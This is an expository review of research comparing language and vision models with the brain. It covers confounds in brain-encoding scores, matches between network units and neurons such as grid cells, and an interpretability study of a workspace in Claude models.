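In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored highest, and in one dataset it reached the noise ceiling. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also scored surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer architecture itself makes a model more brain-like.

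Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed these recordings and found simpler explanations. They focused on a dataset in which people read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner took one image after each sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences randomly into training and test sets, so the two sets often contained sentences from the same passage. Brain scans change slowly, so two scans taken close together are alike regardless of what the person is reading. A model can therefore score well merely by predicting similar activity for sentences from the same passage.

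To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features with no linguistic content. These features contained only which passage a sentence came from and how close it was to the others in that passage. With random splits, they predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. The share of the language model's score for which a simpler set of features accounts is

$$\Omega = 1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{LM}}},$$

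where each $R^2$ is the share of variation in new data that a regression predicts. Suppose the language model predicts 10% of the variation, the simple features predict 12% and both together predict 14%. The language model then adds only 2 percentage points to the simple features, so they account for 80% of its score. For GPT2-XL, the features without linguistic content accounted for 81.5% in one experiment and 62.7% in another.

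Keeping each passage entirely in either the training or the test data removes this problem. It also nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, moving the middle layers from worst to best. The conclusions of studies that used random splits may therefore be wrong about which layers resemble the brain.

With proper train-test splits, a sentence's word count and position in the passage accounted for the whole score of an untrained GPT2-XL. An untrained network can carry this information by accident. One of its functions turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so adding up the activity for each word gives a larger total for a longer sentence. Its random position codes also produce similar activity for sentences at the same position in a passage. The high scores of untrained models are therefore not evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

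The trained GPT2-XL's match with the brain had more to do with language. Most of it came from sentence length, sentence position and static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The sense of ambiguous words and the structure of the sentence, which depend on how words combine, added only a little.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, defends the earlier findings with recordings from six of the people in the same dataset. The brain data still matched 19 language models after Parra reduced it to 50 dimensions, but it did not match models with the same kind of architecture and training objective that were trained on protein sequences instead of text. This is good evidence that training on language matters. The result is also compatible with Feghhi and colleagues' explanation, because a model that has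 never learned English words would fail to match the brain data even if the language models' match came only from word meanings. Removing the models' information about word order lowered some scores by as much as 0.4, which could reflect a loss of grammar or of simpler information about length and position.

Larger language models often match brain recordings more closely, but the reasons are unclear. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) reports that models that understood sentences better also predicted brain activity better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews several studies in which alignment grew with model size. But it also describes work by Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width to isolate the effect of training. With this control, larger models had no advantage, and the contribution of training sometimes shrank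 with size. In another study, a model trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's experience, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Learning to predict text more accurately after that point did not improve the match.

### One story in Mandarin, English and French

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Their main model was multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words. They divided the recording into nine parts and tested each regression on a part that was not used to fit it, which avoids the problem with random splits.

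The model predicted activity in many of the same brain areas in all three languages, but the correlations were small. For whole networks of brain areas, average correlations peaked between 0.016 and 0.038, the highest of which accounts for about 0.14% of the variation. Scans of people listening to a story once are very noisy, so the noise ceiling is also low. But when so little of the signal is predictable, competing explanations are difficult to tell apart.

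Yang and colleagues found that most pairs of layers scored about equally well in most brain areas, even though the layers' representations differed from one another. Each area's best layer also varied from one language to another. The study did not find the order expected if the model and the brain processed language in the same stages, in which early layers would match sensory areas best and later layers would best match areas that combine information over longer periods.

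They then tested two proposed explanations, prediction and compression, for why some layers match the brain better than others. They measured prediction by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word, and compression by estimating how many dimensions a layer's activity effectively uses. Average surprisal fell from layer to layer and dropped sharply at the last one, while the number of dimensions peaked at layer 10. Neither pattern resembled that of the brain scores. The paper describes the brain scores inconsistently, calling their pattern U-shaped but also reporting that the middle layers did best.

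This is evidence that neither measure explains the differences between layers, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that the brain predicts upcoming words. A brain could constantly predict words and still match a layer that predicts them poorly. A more direct test would be to measure whether brain activity changes with the surprisal of each word, rather than averaging surprisal over the whole story.

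Static word vectors from FastText, a much simpler model, predicted brain activity at least as well as multilingual BERT in all three languages. Context did add something, since BERT's last layer made a unique contribution in 46 of 416 brain areas when compared with BERT's input vectors, which made none. But these areas weren't concentrated in the regions that researchers associate with context. Yang and colleagues gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and the story has simple grammar. Longer context and more difficult text might give transformers a larger advantage.

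### Stricter controls

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) set a much higher standard. A model had to predict brain activity better than simple baselines and several strict controls, and reproduce the pattern of relations among brain areas. Removing a particular kind of information from the model, such as surprisal or grammatical boundaries, had to impair the corresponding predictions more than others. The evidence also had to be strong relative to the reliability of the brain recordings. Jia tested six small models, mostly versions of GPT-2 and Qwen, on three existing sets of recordings.

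The strict controls included random features of the same width, the model's own features shifted in time, and features computed from shuffled words. Of 414 comparisons, 196 improved on the simple baselines, but none beat both the baselines and the best strict control. All 146 final decisions were negative. To check that the method could detect a real match, Jia compared recordings from different runs in the same dataset. In one dataset, these comparisons between runs passed the test of relations among brain areas, but comparisons between people in another dataset did not. Artificial data with a built-in signal passed all the tests.

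The study shows how easily a lenient test can give a positive result, but its own negative result is hard to interpret. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation before any controls, so there was little predictive success for the controls to explain. The standard may also be too strict. Even if all eight controls were independent and unrelated to the brain, the best of them would score about 1.4 standard deviations above their average by chance. Some controls also keep real information about language. For example, one computes the model's features with the context reset at each sentence, so a model that matched the brain because of word meanings might fail to beat it.

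Jia's study has no positive control showing that a known feature of language, such as word meaning, could pass the main predictive test in the real recordings. Adding one would show whether the method can detect a match like the one Feghhi and colleagues found. Jia acknowledges that strict controls can remove genuine signals, and limits the conclusion to the models and data studied.

### Making a model match the brain less well

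All of these studies measure correlations. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead changed how well language models match the brain and measured what else changed. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, and brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme.

The researchers continued training each model to predict words in the text while also making brain activity harder to predict from the model's representations. For the second goal, they attached an extra output that learned to predict the scans, then reversed its training signal before passing it back to the rest of the model. The output was thus trained to extract information about the scans, while the rest of the model was trained to remove that information. Control models went through the same procedure with the scans in a random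 order, so there was no real relation between text and brain activity to remove.

The researchers then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the models with reduced brain alignment did significantly worse than the controls. The evidence was clearest for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* data. Its results were inconsistent when the radio stories were used, where the procedure had removed less brain alignment. Averaged over all models, the differences for individual areas such as grammar and meaning weren't significant.

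Merlin and Toneva also trained models to match the brain better. These models did better than the controls in every setting, but the original models still did better in some.

They conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, which is a stronger claim than the results support. The models with reduced alignment predicted words in the test text about as well as the controls, so they could still do their original task. The 200 datasets instead tested whether a simple classifier could extract information about language from the model's representations. The comparison also included only cases where the procedure had reduced brain alignment without harming word prediction. For BERT with the *Harry Potter* data, that meant six of the eight participants.

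Randomly ordering the scans controls for extra training, but not for the kind of information removed. If brain activity reflects word meanings and sentence length, the procedure will remove these from the model, which will then do worse on many language tests. Removing everything that predicts static word vectors might do the same damage. Researchers could test this by replacing the scans with word vectors or another network's activity and running the procedure until the models had lost equal amounts of information. If removing the information that predicts brain activity still did more harm, that would be evidence that the brain and the model share something important beyond word meaning.

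### What prediction shows about shared computation

In Yang and colleagues' study, static word vectors predicted brain activity as well as a transformer did, even though they don't compute anything about a sentence. A model can therefore predict brain activity without performing the same computation as the brain, but its success does show that it contains information also present in the brain's responses. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, similarly regard such predictions as evidence that language models capture dimensions relevant to human language, and ask for evidence about behaviour, timing and causes before anyone claims a shared mechanism.

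When Yamins and colleagues compared a network's layers with visual areas in the brain, neuroscientists already knew the approximate order of those areas, so the team could check whether early layers matched early areas. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody has an equally clear account of the stages of language processing, and argues that researchers therefore can't tell whether a good prediction reflects a real correspondence between mechanisms or only a correlation. For the same reason, if a language model's layers don't match brain areas in a clear order, the model's stages may differ from the brain's, or researchers may be wrong about the brain's stages.

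Carefully chosen sentences would make prediction more informative. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words and are equally long, so their static word vectors have the same sum. If a transformer can predict how brain responses to such pairs differ, word meanings and sentence length can't be the reason. The transformer might still rely on which animal comes first. Adding "it was the cat that the dog chased" would test this, because the cat comes first but the dog does the chasing. If the responses to this sentence in both the model and the brain are more like those to "the dog chased the cat", and the model predicts brain responses to new sentences of the same kinds, both probably represent who did what to whom, though they could work it out by different steps.

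## Comparisons of single units and circuits

A language model and a brain could both represent who did what to whom without having a single matching unit. To find out whether they share parts, researchers have to compare individual units and circuits. A large network has thousands of units, and neuroscientists have described many kinds of neuron, so anyone who searches both will find some that look alike. A match is better evidence of convergence if someone predicted it before looking, and it is no evidence if the modeller built it in.

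### Edge detectors

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field explained why neurons in the primary visual cortex might respond to edges at particular angles. Their model describes each small patch of an image, $I$, as a sum of basic patterns $\phi_i$, and looks for patterns that keep most units silent most of the time. It minimises

$$E = \sum_x \Big(I(x) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i),$$

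where $x$ runs over the pixels and $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$. The first term is the error in the reconstructed patch. The second penalises activity, using a function such as $S(a) = |a|$ that makes one strongly active unit cheaper than several weakly active ones.

Olshausen and Field trained the model on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. Most of the patterns it learned were short edges, each with its own position, angle and width. The outline of an object makes a row of pixels change together. One unit tuned to that edge can account for all of them, while a code with one unit per pixel would need many active units for the same edge.

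The penalty also favours particular units over rotated versions of the same code. Suppose two edges never appear in the same patch, and each has its own unit. The first edge then evokes the response (1, 0), which has a penalty of 1. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the same edge evokes about (0.71, 0.71), which has a penalty of 1.41. The rotation leaves the reconstruction and the kernel unchanged but makes the code less sparse.

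Physiologists had known about these neurons for decades, so Olshausen and Field's model explained a known fact rather than predicting a new one. But nothing in the model required a unit to detect edges, prefer an angle, or even respond to only part of the patch.

The first layer of AlexNet, which learned to label photographs, contains similar edge detectors. Its designers built in part of this similarity. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, traces the convolution and pooling layers of such networks to the simple and complex cells of the cat's visual cortex. Convolution limits each first-layer unit to a small area of the image, but training determines which angle it responds to most strongly. Since two such different objectives produce edge detectors, the structure of natural images probably explains most of the match. This is the clearest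 case of convergence between single units, but it reveals little about later stages of vision.

### High-low frequency detectors

In 2021 Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and colleagues described less familiar units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and called them high-low frequency detectors. These units respond when one side of the area they cover contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, which often happens at the boundary between an object in focus and a blurred background. The researchers found that earlier units that detect fine patterns excite each detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, while earlier units that detect smooth patterns do the opposite. Several other image classifiers had similar units.

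Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported something similar in the primary visual cortex of mice in 2023. They recorded neurons while mice looked at images and trained a network to predict the responses. They then used the network to create a set of images for a given neuron that should all excite it strongly but differ as much as possible from one another. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons responded as predicted.

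The images revealed neurons whose receptive fields have two parts. The neuron requires a fixed pattern in one part but responds to a texture in the other even when the texture shifts position. In natural images that excited these neurons, the border between the two parts tended to line up with object boundaries where the detail became finer or coarser.

Network researchers described the detectors before anyone reported them in a brain, so they could not have copied the idea from neuroscience. But the likeness was found only afterwards, because Ding and colleagues were looking for invariances in general, not testing a prediction from InceptionV1. The likeness is also only partial, because the network's units accept many different patterns on both sides. Nobody has shown that the mouse's detectors are built from the same parts as the network's. It may be possible to check this, because Ding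 and colleagues found the same kind of neuron in a dataset that also maps connections between the recorded cells.

Even units that match exactly might matter little to either system. Lindsay reviews studies of artificial networks in which the sharpness of single units' tuning was much less related to performance than neuroscientists had assumed. In some cases, networks with more selective units performed worse.

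### Preferred axes

Finding striking units that match doesn't show whether the rest do too. Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues (2024) tested whole populations of units. One way to do this is to pair each unit in one system with the most similar unit in the other and average the correlations. The researcher then randomly rotates one system's responses and repeats the comparison. If the original axes, meaning the features that individual units respond to, are not special, the rotation should not change the average correlation.

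If two systems each have one unit for redness and one for softness, and the two features vary independently and equally, the average correlation between matched units is 1. Rotating one system by 45 degrees lowers the average to 0.71. With 100 independent features, a random rotation would lower it to about 0.25. CKA would be 1 in all three cases because it ignores rotation.

Khosla and colleagues found that brains and convolutional networks both favour certain representational axes, in hearing as well as vision. The axes of networks trained on natural images or sounds also aligned with those of the corresponding brain areas. Measures sensitive to these axes distinguished competing models of the brain better than measures that ignore them.

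Shared axes go beyond a shared kernel because many different sets of units have the same kernel, so something must have led both systems to similar units. The cause could be a pressure towards sparse activity, as in Olshausen and Field's model, or that units pass only positive signals, which makes units match in Yamins and Nayebi's theorems. Shared axes are therefore evidence of a shared constraint on how the two systems represent things.

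The axes don't affect how a linear readout generalises, but they can matter for other learners. Khosla and colleagues showed that preferred axes can reduce the wiring that later neurons need and can improve generalisation. For example, if one unit responds to softness, a later neuron needs only one connection to recognise ripe mangoes. A learner biased towards few connections would then use a rule based on softness alone rather than one that combines softness and colour.

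Nobody built these shared axes in, and the test could easily have found none. But each unit in a functional MRI scan is a small block of tissue containing many thousands of neurons, so a match with a scan may reflect how the brain groups similar neurons together rather than what single neurons do.

### Grid cells

Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is at one or a few particular spots. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module have the same spacing between spots, and this spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Grid cells are thought to help with path integration, which is tracking one's position from one's own movements.

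In 2018 two teams, one led by Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei and the other by Andrea Banino, trained networks to track position and found units with grid-like responses. In 2019 Ben Sorscher and colleagues produced clearer hexagonal grids and a theory of why they form. The networks seemed to have arrived at the brain's solution independently, given only a task.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to test whether learning to track position produces units that resemble grid cells. Each network received the starting position and velocity of a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to report where the animal was. The researchers varied the network type, training method, output format and other settings. They counted the task as learned if the error was below 10 centimetres, and a network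 as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for grid-like activity. Most networks learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units, even though most of the settings tried were close to those that had produced them before.

Whether the networks developed grids depended on the form of their output. Networks that gave position as coordinates didn't develop them, and neither did networks whose outputs resembled place cells, with a simple bump of activity around one spot. Grids appeared when each output had a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which real place cells lack.

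Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why the ring matters. Training strengthens the patterns of hidden activity that best help the network reproduce its target outputs. If every output has the same shape, these patterns are waves across the arena, and the wave most prominent in that shape grows fastest. For a narrow bump of width $\sigma_E$ minus a wider one of width $\sigma_I$ with the same total, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency $k$ is

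$$\tilde{P}(k) = e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2}.$$

The wider bump reduces the strength at $k = 0$, which corresponds to uniform activity, from its maximum to zero and moves the peak to a higher frequency. If $\sigma_I$ is twice $\sigma_E$, the favoured wave repeats about every $6.5\,\sigma_E$, so a $\sigma_E$ of 12 centimetres gives a wavelength of about 78 centimetres. When units can't have negative activity, waves in three directions reinforce one another and form a hexagonal lattice.

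The modeller's choice of $\sigma_E$ therefore sets the spacing of the grid. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, wider bumps did produce more widely spaced grids, and almost every network had only one module. When the researchers made the outputs more like real place cells, by varying their widths and giving them several bumps each, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

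Earlier papers described the output as a difference of two bumps with equal peaks, which didn't produce grids. Their code instead used bumps with equal totals. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran 1,086 networks inside the range of bump heights where the theory allows grids. Only one scored above the networks with the standard grid-producing output, and two others with the same settings as that one but different random seeds did not.

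Sorscher and colleagues replied in a note later in 2022 that grids emerge robustly where their theory predicts them and not elsewhere, so the many failures outside that range support the theory. This answers much of the evidence from the large sweep, but it is hard to reconcile with one success in 1,086. Both sides agree that grids emerge only if the outputs have a particular form, so the task alone doesn't produce them. The researchers who chose that form already knew what grid cells looked like, so the likeness was at least partly built in.

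Other results show that grids are only loosely tied to path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) describes grid-like units in a network that navigated by vision and had no memory, so it couldn't have been adding up its movements. The grids were hexagonal only with a low learning rate and strict limits on the size of each weight change. In *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022), an attempt to reproduce one of the 2018 models produced clear grid patterns only with batches of 10 examples, and larger batches produced far fewer grid units.

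Path integration seems to be an easy task in the sense of the contravariance principle, with many solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest adding requirements, such as that the code cover a very large range of positions and be able to correct its own errors. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) similarly derived grid cells from a short list of constraints. In one population of 64 units, every unit fell into one of three modules. This derivation explains grid cells better because its constraints are explicit and independently justified, but it still explains a pattern that was already known. By contrast, older hand-built models predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship across environments and during sleep, and experiments later confirmed this.

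The dispute also exposes a weakness of encoding models. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks of this kind predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet such networks have few realistic grid cells and only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose activity varied along more dimensions tended to score higher, perhaps because the regression had more independent patterns to combine. They regard this evidence as preliminary, but it shows how a network could predict a brain area's activity well without reproducing its best-known cells.

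### Transformers and models of the hippocampus

Attention lets a transformer retrieve information from earlier in its input. Each earlier position $\tau$ has a key $k_\tau$, which works like an address, and a value $v_\tau$, which holds the content. The current position has a query $q$ and, leaving out a scaling factor, receives

$$\sum_\tau \frac{e^{q \cdot k_\tau}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{q \cdot k_{\tau'}}}\, v_\tau.$$

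Hebbian models of memory in the hippocampus store pairs of patterns in the connections between neurons. If the stored connections are $M = \sum_\tau v_\tau k_\tau^T$, then presenting the cue $q$ retrieves

$$Mq = \sum_\tau (q \cdot k_\tau)\, v_\tau.$$

Both sums weight each stored content by how well its address matches the cue, and they differ only in how they convert match strength into weight. If two memories match with strengths 6 and 3, the Hebbian model weights them 2 to 1, while attention weights them about 20 to 1 and so retrieves the better match with less interference from the other.

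James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens used this relation in 2022 to connect transformers with the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, an existing model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. That model learns the layout of an environment and stores the observation made at each position. They built a transformer that works similarly by giving it position codes that it updates after every movement, and by making the keys and queries depend on position and the values on observations. This transformer developed units like place cells and grid cells, and performed much better than the original model.

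The designers of the transformer wanted a better translation system and did not take attention from the hippocampus. Five years later, Whittington and colleagues found a mathematical link between attention and Hebbian memory. They built in more of the similarity between the spatial units, because they had modified the transformer to resemble a model of the hippocampus. Their version updates its position codes in a way that standard language models don't. The link is also to a theory of the hippocampus, so physiologists still need to test whether real hippocampal neurons weight memories as attention does.

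### In-context learning and episodic memory

Language models can pick up a pattern from their prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Part of this ability comes from induction heads. A head is one of the attention operations that run in parallel in a layer. If the text contains "green mango" and later "green" again, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "green" and makes "mango" more likely as the next word.

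People who recall a list of words in any order show a related habit. After recalling one word, they tend to recall a word that was near it in the list, and more often the one after it than the one before. According to the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, this happens because people link each word to a slowly changing mental context:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{in}}.$$

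Here $t_i$ is the context when word $i$ appears, $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is what the word contributes to it, and $\rho$ and $\beta$ are the weights on the previous context and the word's contribution. Recalling a word brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of neighbouring words. The word's contribution became part of the context for later words but not for earlier ones, so recall tends to move forwards.

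Li Ji-An and colleagues (2024) measured how heads in language models spread their attention around an earlier occurrence of the current word. The memory model reproduced this pattern for many induction heads, especially in the middle and later layers. Disabling these heads impaired in-context learning, so they contribute to that ability.

Researchers found this likeness after induction heads and the patterns of human recall had both been described, and nobody had built it in. A shared demand could explain it, since what followed an item last time often helps predict what will follow it now. However, the memory model has adjustable parameters, so it can fit many patterns that peak near the earlier word and favour the words after it. The model was also designed to explain behaviour, so the match doesn't show that the hippocampus, or any other brain area, contains a circuit like an induction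 head.

### A workspace in language models

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that most processing in the brain is specialised and unconscious, but that a small selection of information enters a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts this information widely, so a person can report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in Anthropic's Claude models. They studied this kind of access to information and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

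They started with what a model is able to report. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which is how much a small change in activity $h$ at position $t$ alters the final layer at that position or a later one $t'$, averaged over a thousand texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's output weights gives one direction for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Activity along that direction makes the model more disposed to say the word at some point. Typically no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The researchers called the activity patterns that such small combinations can produce the J-space.

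The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but it has a large effect on reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active although the word never appeared. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps succeeded in 70% of trials on 50 prompts.

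To check whether the J-space was special, the researchers represented the unspoken concepts by another method and divided each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

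Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This resembles the division in workspace theory between deliberate reasoning and automatic skill.

The J-space had these properties only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time. Later stages of processing amplified directions in the J-space up to ten times as strongly as random ones, which the researchers interpret as a form of broadcasting.

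The first similarity was built into the method, which selected directions by whether the model could report them. The theory predicted the other similarities, and the tests for them could have failed. One prediction came from two researchers outside the team, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory and commented on a draft of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they point out that information enters the human workspace in an all-or-none way, called ignition, and propose testing for this with stimuli of graded strength.

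A later analysis gave the model inputs that mixed the names of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, activity followed the proportions. From about the start of the workspace band, activity stayed near the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. This agrees with the prediction, but the model's activity as a whole switched at about the same depth, so the effect isn't specific to the J-space. Many networks that sort inputs into categories might do the same.

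### How similar the workspaces are

The likeness between a transformer's workspace and the one proposed in the brain is mainly in function, not wiring. The brain's proposed workspace depends on neurons with long connections and on loops that keep activity going. A transformer processes each word in a single forward pass, without such loops, although it can carry information forward through the words it writes. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate modules that compete to enter the workspace.

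In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues at Eleos AI Research divide the claim into three. They find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, and they note that a workspace in the full sense of the theory would also need modules that all receive the same broadcast. The method selects directions that have large effects on later words, so these directions might seem to be broadcast widely even if each acts through a separate route. In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the findings, using a model whose weights are public.

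Dehaene and Naccache emphasise that the structure emerged during training, and suggest that a workspace may be a general solution for flexible reasoning. However, part of the broadcasting is built into every transformer, because all layers read from and write to the same residual stream. Training added a preference for a small, reportable part of that stream. The models may also have copied some of the organisation from the human text they learned from, which is full of people reporting thoughts and reasoning in steps. Researchers could test this by looking for a similar structure in a transformer trained only on computer-generated problems.

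The J-space shares all its units with the rest of the language model's processing. Dehaene and Naccache's theory originally assigned the brain's workspace to dedicated neurons, and they still think this is likely. They propose examining large recordings from the prefrontal cortex to see whether the brain uses dedicated neurons or, like the language model, overlapping patterns.

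## What shared structure would allow when interpreting a network

Researchers who interpret a network try to work out from its weights and activity how it reaches its answers. Gurnee and colleagues drew on a theory of the human brain when they interpreted Claude. If networks and brains share structure, theories of the brain should often help with this work, but how much they help depends on where the shared structure lies.

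### Three inferences and what they need

One hope is that a network's features will match human concepts, so that a researcher can label a direction "soft" and rely on the label. The features would have to match even in cases that nobody has checked. Shared geometry does not guarantee this. Softness and colour are two directions in the square formed by the four mangoes, but the diagonals are also directions, and the distances between mangoes do not determine which pair a network uses. A network with the same square might use the diagonal from hard green to soft red, which has no ordinary name. Shared behaviour guarantees even less, because a network that recognises pets by traces of the owner's camera can agree with people about every photograph in a test.

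Researchers also hope that findings in one model will carry over to others. What the models need to share depends on the finding. If two models have the same geometry, a rotation turns one model's activity into the other's, and the same rotation maps a direction found in the first model to the corresponding direction in the second. A finding about a particular unit or circuit carries over only if the models have matching units and connections, which the same geometry does not guarantee.

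The third hope is that methods from neuroscience will work on networks, and vice versa. Lindsay argues that this requires very little shared structure. A method applies to any system that meets its assumptions, and scientists often apply the same analysis to two species and find that they solve a task differently. Transferring a result requires more shared structure than transferring a method. If damage to one brain area impairs face recognition in people, we cannot infer anything about a network unless it divides the work in a similar way to the brain.

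### A microprocessor as a test case

A method can fail to explain anything even when its assumptions hold. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) checked for this by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, which engineers understand at every level. A simulation gave them the chip's complete wiring and the state of all 3,510 transistors as it started three video games.

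They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude from these results that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

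Other methods were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting it. Average activity in parts of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of its computation. An analysis of which parts of the chip influence each other identified some connections correctly and missed others.

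The most relevant result for interpreting networks came from a method that summarised the activity of all the chip's transistors in six components. Some components closely followed the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them did not explain how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out.

Jonas and Kording had complete data, so more data would not have helped, but better experiments might have. They point out that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game. The chip also differs from brains and artificial networks in ways that could make these methods less suitable for it. For instance, a transistor has three terminals, while a neuron has thousands of inputs.

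### Trying the methods on networks

Lindsay proposes testing methods on artificial networks rather than on a chip, because networks have more in common with brains and are just as easy to record and alter. She also regards it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task. With a chip, researchers may think a method led them to an answer they already knew.

When the right answer isn't known, researchers have to check a method's results by experiment. Lindsay suggests four grades for the results: they make no sense, they make sense but suggest no experiment, they suggest an experiment that fails, or they suggest one that succeeds. Her example is a network that reads handwritten digits with noise added to the images. An analysis might divide the network's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the division is right,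 removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate.

Her paper is a proposal that reviews earlier experiments but reports no new ones. These include the studies in which sharply tuned units mattered little, and the comparison of networks with feedback in which similarity scores partly reflected architecture. In that comparison, an analysis of how the networks' activity changed over time indicated the computation more consistently than the scores did. Some methods, such as studying brain rhythms or random variation shared between neurons, don't suit ordinary networks because they need signals that most networks lack.

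Removing parts of a network can be informative when the tasks are well chosen. The Transmitter describes how Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and name 1,700 celebrities from their faces. Disabling some units impaired only face recognition and disabling others impaired only object recognition, while damage to an early layer impaired both equally. The team then trained a network to categorise food. They expected no units to specialise in food, because nobody had found an area of the visual cortex that did, but some units specialised anyway. Other teams have since reported such areas in the human brain.

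This is a good example of a result that appeared in a network before anyone found it in a brain. It concerns how a system divides its work, so it gives no reason to think that the network's food units and the brain's food areas analyse images in the same way. It is also only one success, and nobody knows how many similar predictions have failed. For this reason, Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and reporting every result.

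### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that two networks with the same output can work very differently. Its examples come from Picbreeder, a website where each picture is produced by a network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so one picture shows everything the network does. Visitors chose pictures they liked, and the site produced new ones by randomly changing the networks behind them. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

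Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layers, gave it random weights and trained it to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the usual training method. The two skulls look identical, but the networks differ inside. In the bred network, symmetry appears in early layers, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one particular weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only at the output. Changing any weight distorts the skull meaninglessly.

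Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it uses several separate mechanisms to handle one regularity, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. They tried another set of axes in case the trained network looked tidy along those. It did not, and changing its weights in random directions still broke up the skull image.

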